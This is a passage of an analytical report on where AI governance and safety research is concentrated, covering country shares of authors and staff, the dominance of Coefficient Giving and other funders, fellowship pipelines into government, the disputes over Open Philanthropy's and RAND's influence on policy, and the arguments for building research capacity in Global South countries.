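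The 48.7% figure and ETO's 21% don't necessarily contradict each other, because the two projects studied different subjects and prepared their data differently. Counting both in the same way widens the gap, since 389 of the 692 papers on bias, or 56%, had at least one American author. Shrestha and colleagues checked incomplete author records by hand for a small, selected set of papers. ETO used a model to select tens of thousands, many without a known country. The bias study is probably more accurate for the well-known papers in a narrow field, while ETO captures many obscure ones that a hand search would miss.

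### Writers and seats

The International AI Safety Report, which began at the Bletchley summit in 2023, is the closest the field has to a shared scientific assessment. Bengio and colleagues list 33 writers with their employers. Eleven work for American organisations and eleven for British ones, which together make up two-thirds of the writers, the same share as on McAleese's staff list. Five work in the EU and two in Canada. One, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, works for a Chinese organisation. Two are independent, and the last works for Telic Research, whose location is unclear. No writer has an employer in Africa, Latin America or India.

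The British share is partly due to how the report is organised. Nine of the 14 people in the report's secretariat come from the UK AI Security Institute, and the other five come from Mila in Montreal. The chair, Bengio, is also at Mila but is not among the 33.

The advisers and reviewers come from a wider range of places than the writers. Of the 24 senior advisers, nine have American employers and four have British ones. Two work at Tsinghua University in China, one works in Brazil and one in Chile. Civil-society reviewers included Digital Futures Lab in India, the African Centre for Technology Studies and AI Safety Asia.

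The report also has an expert panel nominated by governments and international bodies. Bengio and colleagues name 29 countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. The United States is not among them, although the list may be incomplete. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full control of the text. A country can therefore have a nominee on the panel but nobody among the people who decide what the report covers.

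The 2026 International AI Safety Report dropped bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition had covered, to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI. Bengio and colleagues say they wanted to complement other assessments, including that of the new UN panel. Several of the dropped topics are central to the work of the Cape Town groups. There is no evidence that different writers would have chosen otherwise, but the people with most reason to object were mainly reviewers and advisers rather than writers.

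The UN panel is the most evenly spread of the four counts. *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), from IISD, a Canadian think tank on sustainable development, lists the countries of all 40 members. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and 34 other countries have one each. The Gini coefficient across these 37 countries, calculated as for the papers on bias, is 0.07. Africa has eight members, or 20%, and Latin America and the Caribbean have four. The Indian member is Balaraman Ravindran, who heads CeRAI.

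This evenness results from the selection rules. The UN says the membership reflects gender, geography and different levels of technological development. The secretary-general chose the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the UN's *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. The panel's makeup shows that qualified people exist in many countries, but it doesn't measure how many work in each.

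Counting by nationality also hides some concentration among employers. CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* reported that the French member, Joelle Barral, is a senior director at Google DeepMind and that the Ethiopian member, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, works at a Microsoft laboratory. The International AI Safety Report lists people by employer, which hides nationality instead. Marietje Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament, counts as American there because she has a post at Stanford.

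The United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, opposed the UN panel despite its broad membership. The General Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to a UN press release (2026). The American representative called the panel and the related governmental dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate.

### Why the counts disagree

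| Count | US | UK | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff on McAleese's list (2025) | 37% | 30% | 7% | 0% |
| AI safety articles, ETO (2019 to 2024) | 21% | 4% | 12% | 4% |
| Highly cited AI safety articles, ETO | 30% | 6% | 16% | 2% |
| First authors of AI bias papers, Shrestha and colleagues | 49% | 7% | 7% | 3% |
| Writers of the International AI Safety Report (2026) | 33% | 33% | 3% | 0% |
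| Members of the UN panel (2026) | 5% | 2.5% | 5% | 2.5% |

Britain's share varies the most, from about a third of the staff and of the International AI Safety Report's writers to only 4% of the articles. Its strength is in policy groups and a government institute, whose reports ETO's definition mostly excludes. Many of these organisations focus on the risks that McAleese's list and the International AI Safety Report both cover. A list centred on digital rights would give Britain a smaller share, and one centred on regulating current AI products would give Brussels a larger one.

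China, by contrast, has a larger share of articles than of staff or writers. Much of its research takes place in universities and state laboratories that people compiling lists in English may not recognise as AI safety organisations. The bias data also suggest that its researchers are more active on technical subjects than on governance, since Chinese institutions led 17% of the papers on language models but about 1% of the general work on fairness. Both counts may understate China's share, because ETO's data leave out Chinese-language articles and the bias study probably under-represents them.

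Some work, such as GobLab's assessments of Chilean public-sector algorithms, would hardly appear in any of the four counts. The laboratory is not on McAleese's list, and a database of English-language articles would miss most of its work. The counts also give no extra weight to the think-tank reports that legislators use. RAND's framework for protecting model weights and CNAS's estimate of smuggled chips each shaped a policy debate more than most academic articles do, but an article count would treat each as one paper at most.

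## How money and careers keep the work in a few places

AI governance research stays in Washington, London and a few other cities partly because its donors and training programmes favour those places. One American funder, Coefficient Giving, supplies most of the philanthropic money for AI safety, a category that usually includes governance. A handful of fellowships bring in many of the new researchers, who then work for governments, AI companies and the groups that trained them.

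### Who pays the main institutions

CSET relies on gifts. Its *Funding Policy* groups donors by how much they have given, and lists only Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) at $10 million or more. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy gave the centre $42 million in 2021, on top of the start-up money. Google's charitable arm and Elon Musk's foundation each gave between $1 million and $10 million. Apple, Microsoft and the data company Scale AI each gave less than $200,000, and Nvidia less than $15,000.

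RAND's income is much larger and mostly public. Its revenue for fiscal year 2025 was $469.7 million after subcontracts, and the breakdown in RAND's *How We're Funded* implies that US federal agencies paid about 71% of it. Contributions and foundation grants made up about 19%, and private companies less than 1%. Philanthropy matters far more to the AI work, since donors pay for the Center on AI, Security, and Technology. Two gifts reported by Politico and four in Open Philanthropy's grant records, all since April 2023, total $39.5 million, including $10 million for biosecurity. The largest, described in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, was $10.5 million in October 2023. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, was free to decide how to spend it, and he divided it among a technology policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a new centre for China studies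 and a research fund.

GovAI has no comparable government income. It spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024 and more than the $10 million a year allocated to the US government's testing centre. It thanked Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn finances. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* records one grant of $2.8 million, almost a quarter of that year's spending, and Coefficient Giving had made another grant the month before. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, provides most of the money that Coefficient Giving directs.

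CNAS and CSIS have a wider mix of donors, including defence contractors, technology companies and allied governments as well as foundations. Both publish lists of donors grouped by the amount given. CNAS also received several Open Philanthropy grants for work on advanced AI. One of them, in 2020, went to the researcher Paul Scharre, who later argued for licensing advanced AI. CSIS's Wadhwani AI Center is named after Romesh Wadhwani, a software entrepreneur. Of the four Washington institutions, CSIS probably depends least on the donors who support AI safety.

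### One dominant funder

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates what each major funder gave to AI safety in 2025. Its estimates add up to about $554 million, of which Coefficient Giving gave $400 million, or 72%. Coefficient's own figure is $351 million, which would lower its share to about 70%. With either figure, the total covers technical research as well as governance and counts some money twice, because the funders also give to one another. The list leaves out foundations outside the AI safety field and governments, including the Canadian and British agencies that support the Cape Town groups.

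Coefficient Giving committed $168 million for AI in 2024 and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. It is moving quickly because its staff think very powerful AI may arrive within a few years. They also expect new donors to enter the field, so they want organisations to be large enough to use that money well.

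New donors may already be reducing Coefficient's share. The *Bulletin* projects that in 2026 Longview will direct about $350 million and the OpenAI Foundation, which gave the field nothing in 2025, will give $250 million. If those estimates are right, Coefficient's share would fall to about 56%. The estimates are rough because the Longview figure doubles the growth in its running total over the first half of the year.

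Coefficient Giving sees its own dominance as a problem. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it acknowledged blind spots, such as having been slow to expand its funding of technical safety research. Many of its main grantees want no single source to provide more than half of their money. Coefficient also argued that groups working on European policy do better with recognisably European funders, and conservative groups with conservative ones, because officials look at who funds them. Some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy also "may not be a good fit for Good Ventures", Coefficient's biggest partner.

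Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025, including just over $200 million from outside donors, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Their contributions had more than doubled since the previous year, but about four-fifths of the money still came from one couple's fortune.

#### How funders find grantees

An unknown researcher has few ways to reach these funders. The *Bulletin* notes that Coefficient usually finds grantees through its own research, and that Macroscopic, a Swiss funder, doesn't reply to most proposals. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, had posted no grant updates since early 2024 and was looking for new leaders in April 2026.

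Fast grantmaking also favours people with a known record. A typical Coefficient grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. In 2026 Coefficient approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, to start an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation. A funder can assess a Fields medallist much faster than an unpublished lawyer in Lagos. Open Philanthropy said it gave RAND $2.5 million for training and research because it was impressed by Matheny's earlier work at IARPA, CSET and the White House.

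Funders have good reason to back people with a strong record, because policy research is hard to judge in advance and a bad grant wastes time as well as money. But relying on a record misses people the funder has never met. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) defends open applications for that reason and predicts that many of the new fund's best grants will be for projects its staff would not have thought to request.

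### How much goes abroad

Coefficient's public grant notices give the recipient, amount, date and area of work, but not the country, so finding the share that goes outside the United States and Britain would mean sorting them by hand. The *Bulletin* counted 226 for AI safety in 2025 alone. Open Philanthropy's recommended grants outside those two countries include $2 million over two years for Mila in Montreal, $580,236 for Good Ancestors in Australia, $212,510 for the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, which works in Spanish on catastrophic risks, and $130,000 for ETH Zürich, a Swiss university.

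With the $294,000 for the Nairobi fellowship that seems to have become ILINA, these five grants total about $3.2 million. Open Philanthropy promised one British think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, £4 million (about $5.1 million) over three years and offered to match up to £3 million of other donations. In 2026, two American research groups, Redwood Research and Epoch AI, were expected to receive more than $138 million between them.

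The five grants are only examples, and the total outside the two countries is certainly higher. But it would take dozens of grants the size of Mila's to reach a tenth of what Coefficient committed to AI in 2026.

Coefficient's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, accepted applications from anywhere but warned that grants to charities outside the United States might need extra checks. One reason is that American tax law requires a private foundation giving to a foreign charity either to establish that the charity is equivalent to an American public charity or to monitor how it spends the money. ILINA avoided the problem by taking donations through a Californian charity, but a group needs a contact in California to do that.

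The size of the grants is another obstacle. The call offered $200,000 to $2 million a year, while the Strathmore law centre in Nairobi gets about $67,000 a year in core support from the Ford Foundation. A small group would have to triple its budget to qualify for the smallest grant, and then replace the money within two years.

In June 2026 Coefficient opened a separate call for research on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in low- and middle-income countries. It expected to give $10–30 million, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). That is equal to 1–3% of its planned spending on AI safety that year. The research need not take place in those countries, and the university was advertising the call to its own researchers in Arizona.

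### Fellowships and where their alumni go

GovAI received 18,000 applications for its three-month fellowships in 2025 and took 81 fellows, or about 0.45%, though the director's note in the same annual report gives the number of fellows as 74. In 2024 it received 9,700 applications and, judging by the growth rate it reports, took 36 fellows, or 0.37%. The acceptance rate rose slightly even as applications nearly doubled, because GovAI opened a third round in Washington.

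These figures overstate how many good candidates GovAI turned away, because one person can apply to several rounds and chatbots have probably made applications quicker to write. But even if only one application in twenty came from someone capable of the work, GovAI would still have had 900 such applications for 81 places. Applications for LawAI's research fellowships rose similarly, from 638 in 2024 to 6,089 in 2025.

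About 60% of GovAI's alumni hold a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the others are in graduate school, temporary posts or other fields, including technical AI safety. The 60% figure doesn't measure how much the fellowship contributed, because GovAI selects people who already want such a career and had a good chance of finding one. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be more informative, but GovAI's first full database of alumni careers, built in 2025, covers only those who got in.

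GovAI's 2025 fellows have gone to the UK AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and LawAI, among others. It also hosts visiting scholars for a year and has seconded some to the OECD and the British government. It planned to take about 100 fellows in 2026 and to run a part-time course for congressional staff that autumn.

LawAI's strongest link is with Brussels. Two of its former scholars joined the European AI Office in 2025, and two more, along with a former summer fellow, had accepted jobs there for 2026. If all five joined the unit that supervises the most capable models, they would be a large number for a team that had 36 staff in July 2026. LawAI also hires its own fellows. Alexandra Jumper, one of the lawyers who counted the AI provisions in the 2026 defence act, was a summer fellow there.

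Horizon Institute for Public Service places people in government. In 2022, Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for Horizon's first fellows. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a non-profit pay the salary of someone working in a federal office. By October 2023, Horizon fellows were working for the majority leader's three main Senate partners on AI legislation, in the defence, homeland security and state departments, and at RAND and CSET. The Senate Commerce Committee later hired its fellow as permanent staff.

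Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, told Politico that fellowships like this exist because the government lacks technical staff, and that he hoped they would one day be unnecessary. He describes the need fairly, but an office that cannot afford a specialist will usually accept a free one, so whoever pays for the specialists influences which subjects the office understands well.

#### Visas, clearances and the companies

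Most of these programmes expect people to spend time in London, Washington or Cambridge, which is harder for foreigners. GovAI lists visas among its staff costs. In 2026 Coefficient Giving advertised for someone to handle its American immigration cases, a post that a small think tank could not afford. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visa petitions for workers outside the United States. The H-1B is the usual permit for skilled workers, and the fee could be as large as a junior researcher's annual salary.

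Government jobs have stricter limits. With narrow exceptions, only citizens can get an American security clearance, and most federal jobs are also closed to foreigners. British vetting normally requires several years' residence, and EU institutions mainly hire citizens of member states. A Kenyan fellow can therefore do research in London but would find it very hard to move into the government ministries where British and American alumni gain much of their influence. An American clearance generally lapses after two years without work that needs it, which gives holders a reason to stay near Washington.

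AI companies attract people to the same places, since most of their staff live around San Francisco or in London. Coefficient thinks many staff at frontier AI companies could do more good by starting their own organisations, and in 2026 it launched Project Tailwind to find and fund such founders. Company experience is useful for this work, but recruiting from these companies is unlikely to produce many founders in cities such as Jakarta.

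Competition for talent also raises costs. Coefficient encourages its grantees to pay higher salaries to attract people, which helps those groups but makes it harder for groups without such a funder to keep their best researchers.

### How the parts reinforce one another

Money, jobs and trust circulate within the same group of people and organisations, as a few careers show. Ryan Fugate was GovAI's director of operations until June 2025 and then went to Coefficient Giving, where Fugate led work on Project Tailwind. Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, now leads Coefficient's work on AI policy in Washington. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, heads a new group called Resolution. Coefficient gave Resolution $160 million in 2026, which is Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far and nearly twice the AI Security Institute's annual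 budget.

The boards overlap as well. Helen Toner sits on GovAI's board, and LawAI's board includes Jonas Freund of GovAI and Robert Trager of Oxford. GovAI's policy director, Markus Anderljung, is an adjunct fellow at CNAS. Zwetsloot worked at CSET before starting Horizon, and Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

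A funder that wants a reliable opinion on a new applicant will ask people already working in the field. They are most likely to know applicants who did a fellowship with one of them, and those applicants most likely live in London or Washington. When such an applicant gets a grant, the new group opens where its founder and first recruits already live, and it soon offers jobs to the next set of fellows. This pattern continues when governments change. When Biden left office, most of the leading people on the administration's AI team went to universities and think tanks, and some to the AI industry, according to Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI policy team*.

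Some of this was deliberate. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, an early account of its strategy, describes scholarships, career advice and grants to groups like GovAI as ways to find capable people who shared its goals. Few people worked on the subject, so training more was a sensible plan, and it succeeded. As a result, many senior people in the field had an early job or grant funded by Open Philanthropy.

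A different funder can start research in a different place, as Canadian and British aid money did in Cape Town and the Inter-American Development Bank did at GobLab in Santiago. Those groups study AI systems already in use, partly because their funders were interested in development.

### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's influence

A 2023 Politico investigation made these links politically controversial. Critics of the links were mostly researchers concerned with AI's present harms. Deborah Raji, a researcher at Berkeley, thought that a focus on human extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, a co-author of the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argued that Congress might legislate on AI only once, so focusing on speculative risks would take attention from real ones.

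Other critics objected to the arrangement itself. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman and former chair of the congressional ethics office's board, wanted full disclosure and compared the programme to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy staff through another foundation.

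Links to AI companies made this worse. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended the grants to RAND, was on Anthropic's board in 2023. In September 2023, Matheny joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, and he left the trust in December. Raji feared that licensing advanced AI, which several people in the network supported, would protect the companies that could afford to comply.

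Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that rules for frontier models would burden those companies and spare smaller ones. He said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic and that many grantees did not share the foundation's worries about catastrophe. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. Zwetsloot denied that Horizon selected fellows for their beliefs or sent them to particular offices.

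Politico had some evidence against the denial about beliefs. In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. The document suggests that shared interests helped candidates in the first round, but not that later fellows had to hold any particular view.

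#### RAND and the Biden executive order

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October. Lifeboat Foundation's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role* (2023), which reproduces the article's summary, calls RAND's researchers "a driving force" behind the new reporting requirements for AI companies and says RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, a Politico newsletter on the findings, also described unease inside RAND.

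An AI researcher whom Politico did not name said that a think tank gives technical assistance when it helps officials carry out their own priorities, but that RAND had become an "influence operation" by being the first to recommend key provisions. The conservative outlet Liberty Nation repeated the distinction. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, answered that its job is to do research and share it with policymakers, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023).

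The distinction is hard to apply because think tanks exist to suggest things that officials haven't thought of. California's working group on frontier AI also supplied wording for a law, but the governor had publicly asked for its advice and anyone could read the report. RAND's contribution was less open. In April 2023 its researcher Jeff Alstott sent a licensing proposal to several members of another donor's network. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff of both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the internet. RAND explained that the paper was unfinished.

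Politico's reporting supports the claim that RAND influenced the order, but it has much less evidence that Open Philanthropy told RAND what to recommend. Matheny and Alstott had worked on technology policy in the White House before the 2023 gifts, and Open Philanthropy gave money because it liked Matheny's record. The gifts more likely helped people who already held these views hire more staff and reach more officials. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but other laws still use its compute threshold.

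The network's agenda was also broader than its critics feared. CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy in its first years and spent most of its effort on China, chips and military AI, which suggests that the funder did not tell it to concentrate on extinction risk.

### Industry money and criticism from the right

Technology companies and investors also pay for influence, often on the other side. Before Horizon existed, Schmidt Futures, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's philanthropic venture, indirectly paid the salaries of staff in Biden's science office. Winters (2022) wrote in *Playing Both Sides*, for the privacy group EPIC, that Schmidt was heavily invested in AI companies at the time.

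By 2024 industry had organised against strict rules for frontier models. The forum post *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* quotes a Politico report on a loose campaign led by IBM and Meta, with support from Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who had called for regulation the year before, was now asking exactly which harm a law would prevent. The campaign weakens the claim that strict rules favoured large companies, since several of the largest opposed them, though it doesn't disprove it, because the companies' interests differ and OpenAI's Sam Altman had asked Congress for licensing.

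Under Trump, Andreessen Horowitz, a firm with $90 billion in assets that favours minimal regulation, became a key adviser to the White House and to Republican staff in Congress (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026, *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy*). Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Trump dropped a planned executive order on AI in May 2026 after Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, lobbied against it. Kahn adds that much of Trump's own movement wants AI regulated.

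Republicans have taken up the earlier criticism of Open Philanthropy. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies that AI fellows might be shaping policy to benefit their funders. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) cites records released under freedom of information law showing that Matheny, while in the White House, recruited Benjamin Buchanan from CSET under the 1970 act. Buchanan then helped design the limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic later supported.

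The documents are weaker evidence than the headline suggests. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, so CSET's donors did not pay for his White House work. Open Philanthropy's first grant to CSET also came two years before Anthropic existed. Buchanan replied that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior staff, and that both Biden and Trump had used the act to hire AI experts. The *Examiner* itself points out that donors often choose people who already agree with them.

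Industry has a more direct financial interest in the outcome than philanthropy does, and often easier access to lawmakers. Philanthropy funds more of the research. A member of Congress may therefore hear from both a company's lobbyist and a donor-funded fellow, but have no staff whom Congress has trained and paid to judge between them.

Some people in the effective altruism movement worry instead that funders' ties to AI companies make them too cautious. A comment on the forum post *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship, and EA* cites the activist Holly Elmore's complaint that funders avoid public campaigns to pause AI because they want to keep their influence inside the companies. The commenter called this unhealthy but also accused Politico of bad faith. If Elmore is right, these ties would have weakened calls for regulation, the opposite of what Cruz alleged.

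### What disclosure and conflict rules can show

Disclosure at these institutions varies widely, and none of them lets an outsider trace a donor's money to a particular report.

| Organisation | Donors | Amounts |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Named, apart from some anonymous ones | In bands, with no upper limit on the top one |
| RAND | Named if they gave at least $100,000 | Totals for each type of source |
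| GovAI | Main funders named | Total spending only |
| LawAI | Not named in its 2025 report | Total spending only |

CSET's top donor band is "$10,000,000+", so a reader who saw only that could not know that Open Philanthropy had given almost ten times that much. RAND lists Coefficient Giving next to donors of a few hundred thousand dollars. It also lists several donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts through which people can give anonymously. RAND identifies Coefficient as the adviser behind one gift from the National Philanthropic Trust, but names no adviser in a second entry for the same trust.

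Coefficient's own records are more useful because they give the amount and purpose of many grants, but they are also incomplete. The *Bulletin* could not determine how much Coefficient had given to AI safety in unpublished grants.

Conflict-of-interest rules cover a narrower risk. CSET staff must report outside interests to their managers, who review them twice a year and whenever a new project starts. This would catch a researcher with shares in a chip company, and managers can take someone off a project. The register is internal, so readers can't check how often that has happened. RAND says its guidelines stop funders from influencing its findings, but this is also hard to check from outside.

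Lobbying law has a similar gap. Professional lobbyists in Washington must register and report their spending, but an executive who phones the president generally doesn't have to. A think tank that briefs congressional staff on a draft idea usually doesn't either.

In 2025 Moskovitz moved an Anthropic stake reportedly worth about $500 million to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He can no longer profit from it personally, but part of the conflict remains because the charity will have more to give away if Anthropic does well. Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic, and the OpenAI Foundation's wealth consists largely of its stake in OpenAI. Much of the money for studying how to restrain these companies may therefore rise and fall with their value. That doesn't make the research wrong, but readers can't see the connection if a disclosure list names only the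 foundation.

Funders' influence is hardest to detect when it prevents work from being done. A researcher who expects to need another grant may avoid a subject without being asked to, and a group without funding publishes nothing to examine. Lists of rejected proposals would reveal more about a funder's preferences than lists of grants, but funders rarely publish them.

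## The case for building capacity in other countries, and the objections

Researchers tend to move to Washington and London for money and careers, so groups in other countries will grow slowly unless funders and governments pay for them. Capacity here means people with the training, time and salary to study AI rules and advise the officials who make them. The case for funding it depends on what these people could do that researchers in the main centres can't. There are serious objections to every part of that case, and some of them are right.

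### Laws that reach foreign companies

Legislatures far from the main centres are drafting AI laws, and several drafts would bind companies based abroad. Okolo and Raji describe a Chilean bill that would cover any AI system operating in Chile, even if its owner runs it from another country. A Mexican bill of April 2024 has a similar reach and would require a regulator's approval before deployment. Brazil's main AI bill would require a risk assessment before a system goes on the market. About 38 of Africa's 55 countries already have data protection laws that regulate automated processing of personal data.

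Some of the drafts suggest that legislators need more expert help. The Nigerian House of Representatives gave four merged AI bills a second reading in December 2024. One would require risk assessments but doesn't sort risks into levels, so a spam filter and a medical system might face the same duty. Critics of a Kenyan bill that would license AI and robotics said it could hinder innovation and lacked an effective means of enforcement. A few full-time specialists could probably have caught such problems early.

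The obvious objection is that the leading developers, and the governments with power over them, are in a handful of countries. If those countries agree on good rules, they may remove most of the danger, and others can copy the rules later, as many copied the EU's data protection law. *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, a GovAI post by Adan from before the 2023 Bletchley summit, sets out this view fairly before arguing against it.

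The objection is largely right about the training of frontier models. Chile can't inspect a data centre in Texas, and a company that dislikes a small country's law can stop selling there. India and Brazil have more leverage because companies want their users. But many of the bills also cover the use of AI, and a Chilean hospital or a Nigerian bank can't leave the country to avoid them. The quality of local law matters to these institutions whatever the US government decides.

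In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), who were all part of the ILINA Program in Nairobi, dispute the objection's premise. They argue that highly capable AI with dangerous goals could emerge in countries such as India and Singapore, which might host the computers that train it or supply the human feedback that shapes it. Developers there could also fine-tune an open model, that is, train a published model further.

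Their evidence about computers was thin. India's fastest machine ranked 75th in the world in 2023, and they acknowledged that OpenAI seemed to have trained GPT-3 in Ohio and GPT-4 in Iowa. They thought countries like India were unlikely to lose access to the best chips, but the short-lived American rule of 2025 would have capped sales to most such countries. According to Brookings' *How to Bridge the Global AI Divide*, Africa and Latin America together have 3% of the world's AI computing capacity. India is the most likely exception to this shortage, since Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of data centres there.

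The point about fine-tuning is stronger, because fine-tuning takes far less computing power. Many AI tools for biology also take far less, and the ones RAND surveyed came from 76 countries. Adan points out that if one country fails to stop the publication of a dangerous one, the whole world may suffer.

Abungu and colleagues propose that countries where developers fine-tune the most advanced models require risk assessments, and official approval before release if the risk is severe. They concede that this needs strong regulators, which most Global South countries have lacked, but cite the tax authorities of India and Singapore as evidence that those countries can run effective agencies when the goal matters enough to them. That answers the objection for those two countries but not for most others.

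### Votes and coalitions

Poorer countries have sometimes changed international rules by acting together. Abungu and colleagues' best example is about medicines. The World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on intellectual property required all members to protect patents, including drug patents, for at least 20 years. As AIDS spread in South Africa, Brazil and elsewhere, African members argued that public health should come before patents, and asked for a special meeting on how to interpret the agreement.

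At Doha in November 2001, the WTO's members declared that each government could decide when to let another manufacturer make a patented drug without the owner's consent. A decision in August 2003 allowed countries without drug factories to import the copies. The African members had asked for a particular reading of the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, and a delegation needs lawyers to make such a request.

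India did something similar before the Paris climate agreement of 2015. It insisted that rich countries had caused most of the problem and should do most of the work. The final text says developed countries "should" lead with absolute emissions cuts and only encourages developing countries to move towards them.

Because the WTO decides by consensus, developing countries could hold up a trade deal that rich countries wanted. They have no such power over AI companies. The vote that appointed the UN scientific panel over American objections, for example, imposed no duty on any American developer. Votes can create institutions and set their agendas, which is useful, but they can't force companies to open their laboratories to inspection.

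A coalition might also use its votes to weaken safety rules. Abungu and colleagues worry that governments will come to see highly capable AI as essential to development, and might then press for looser international rules, relax privacy law to attract developers and tolerate bad conditions for data workers. A report from a consultancy and the University of Pretoria cited a forecast that AI could double growth rates in countries such as the United States and China by 2035. It urged African countries to adopt AI, arguing that even a fraction of that growth would transform their economies.

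Abungu and colleagues suggest training conferences to teach officials about the risks. But a conference run by people already convinced of a danger is close to lobbying. Officials would learn more from economists and engineers in their own country who could test the growth forecast and the claims about catastrophe. Those experts might recommend looser rules, so a funder who would accept only one answer shouldn't pay for them.

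### Local knowledge, model access and imported agendas

Researchers who live with a problem often rank it differently from those who don't. In May 2026 CCG, a Delhi research centre, and the Global Network Initiative (GNI) asked the UN's new dialogue on AI governance to look beyond nuclear and biological dangers and pay more attention to cybersecurity, human rights, democracy and the exploitation of people who label data for AI systems (CCG and GNI, 2026). Galdon Clavell and Magaard count only two Global South countries, Kenya and Singapore, among the eleven members of the network of government institutes.

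Local knowledge also affects whether a rule works. Okolo (2026) argues in *Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building* that people who write rules without involving the countries that will apply them can't take account of those countries' legal traditions, institutions and means of enforcement.

Outsiders can still learn a great deal. Eticas, a Spanish group, found the faults in the Latin American model that scored children. But an outside audit ends when the auditors deliver their report, and a local group's main advantage may be that it stays. GobLab, for example, is still in Santiago when a Chilean agency changes an algorithm.

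#### Access to models

Small groups rarely see unreleased models, which companies show mainly to a few governments and specialist testers. Adan, Trager and colleagues (2024) argue in *Voice and Access in AI*, a paper from Oxford, that security is part of the reason. States that host developers restrict access because the same model can serve civilian and harmful purposes. They consider options ranging from building a national model to "structured access", in which people use someone else's model under set conditions. They recommend safety guarantees that would make the host states more willing to share.

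In *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026) go further and ask the G7 for enforceable guarantees of access to compute, data, models and platforms. Even the British and American testing institutes rely on voluntary agreements with companies. G7 governments are therefore unlikely to win firmer rights for a ten-person group in Nairobi, and the objection holds for research on unreleased models.

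It matters much less for the systems that most of these groups study. The auditors of Robot Laura, the Brazilian hospital system, needed only patient records. A group could also test models just below the frontier. GovAI's *Entrepreneur-in-Residence*, an advertisement for people who want to start organisations, notes that many evaluators turn down requests to test such models because they lack staff. It suggests a new organisation that would mostly license other people's tests and run them quickly. Such an organisation could work from Chennai as easily as from London.

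Computing power is a smaller obstacle than it sounds. Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* reports a speaker's estimate that Africa needs 2.5 million hours a year on AI chips and has 5% of that. About 285 chips running continuously would supply the full amount, so the estimate is too small to cover the whole economy and probably describes the needs of researchers and small developers. Renting the full amount at an assumed $3 an hour would cost $7.5 million a year.

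#### Whose questions

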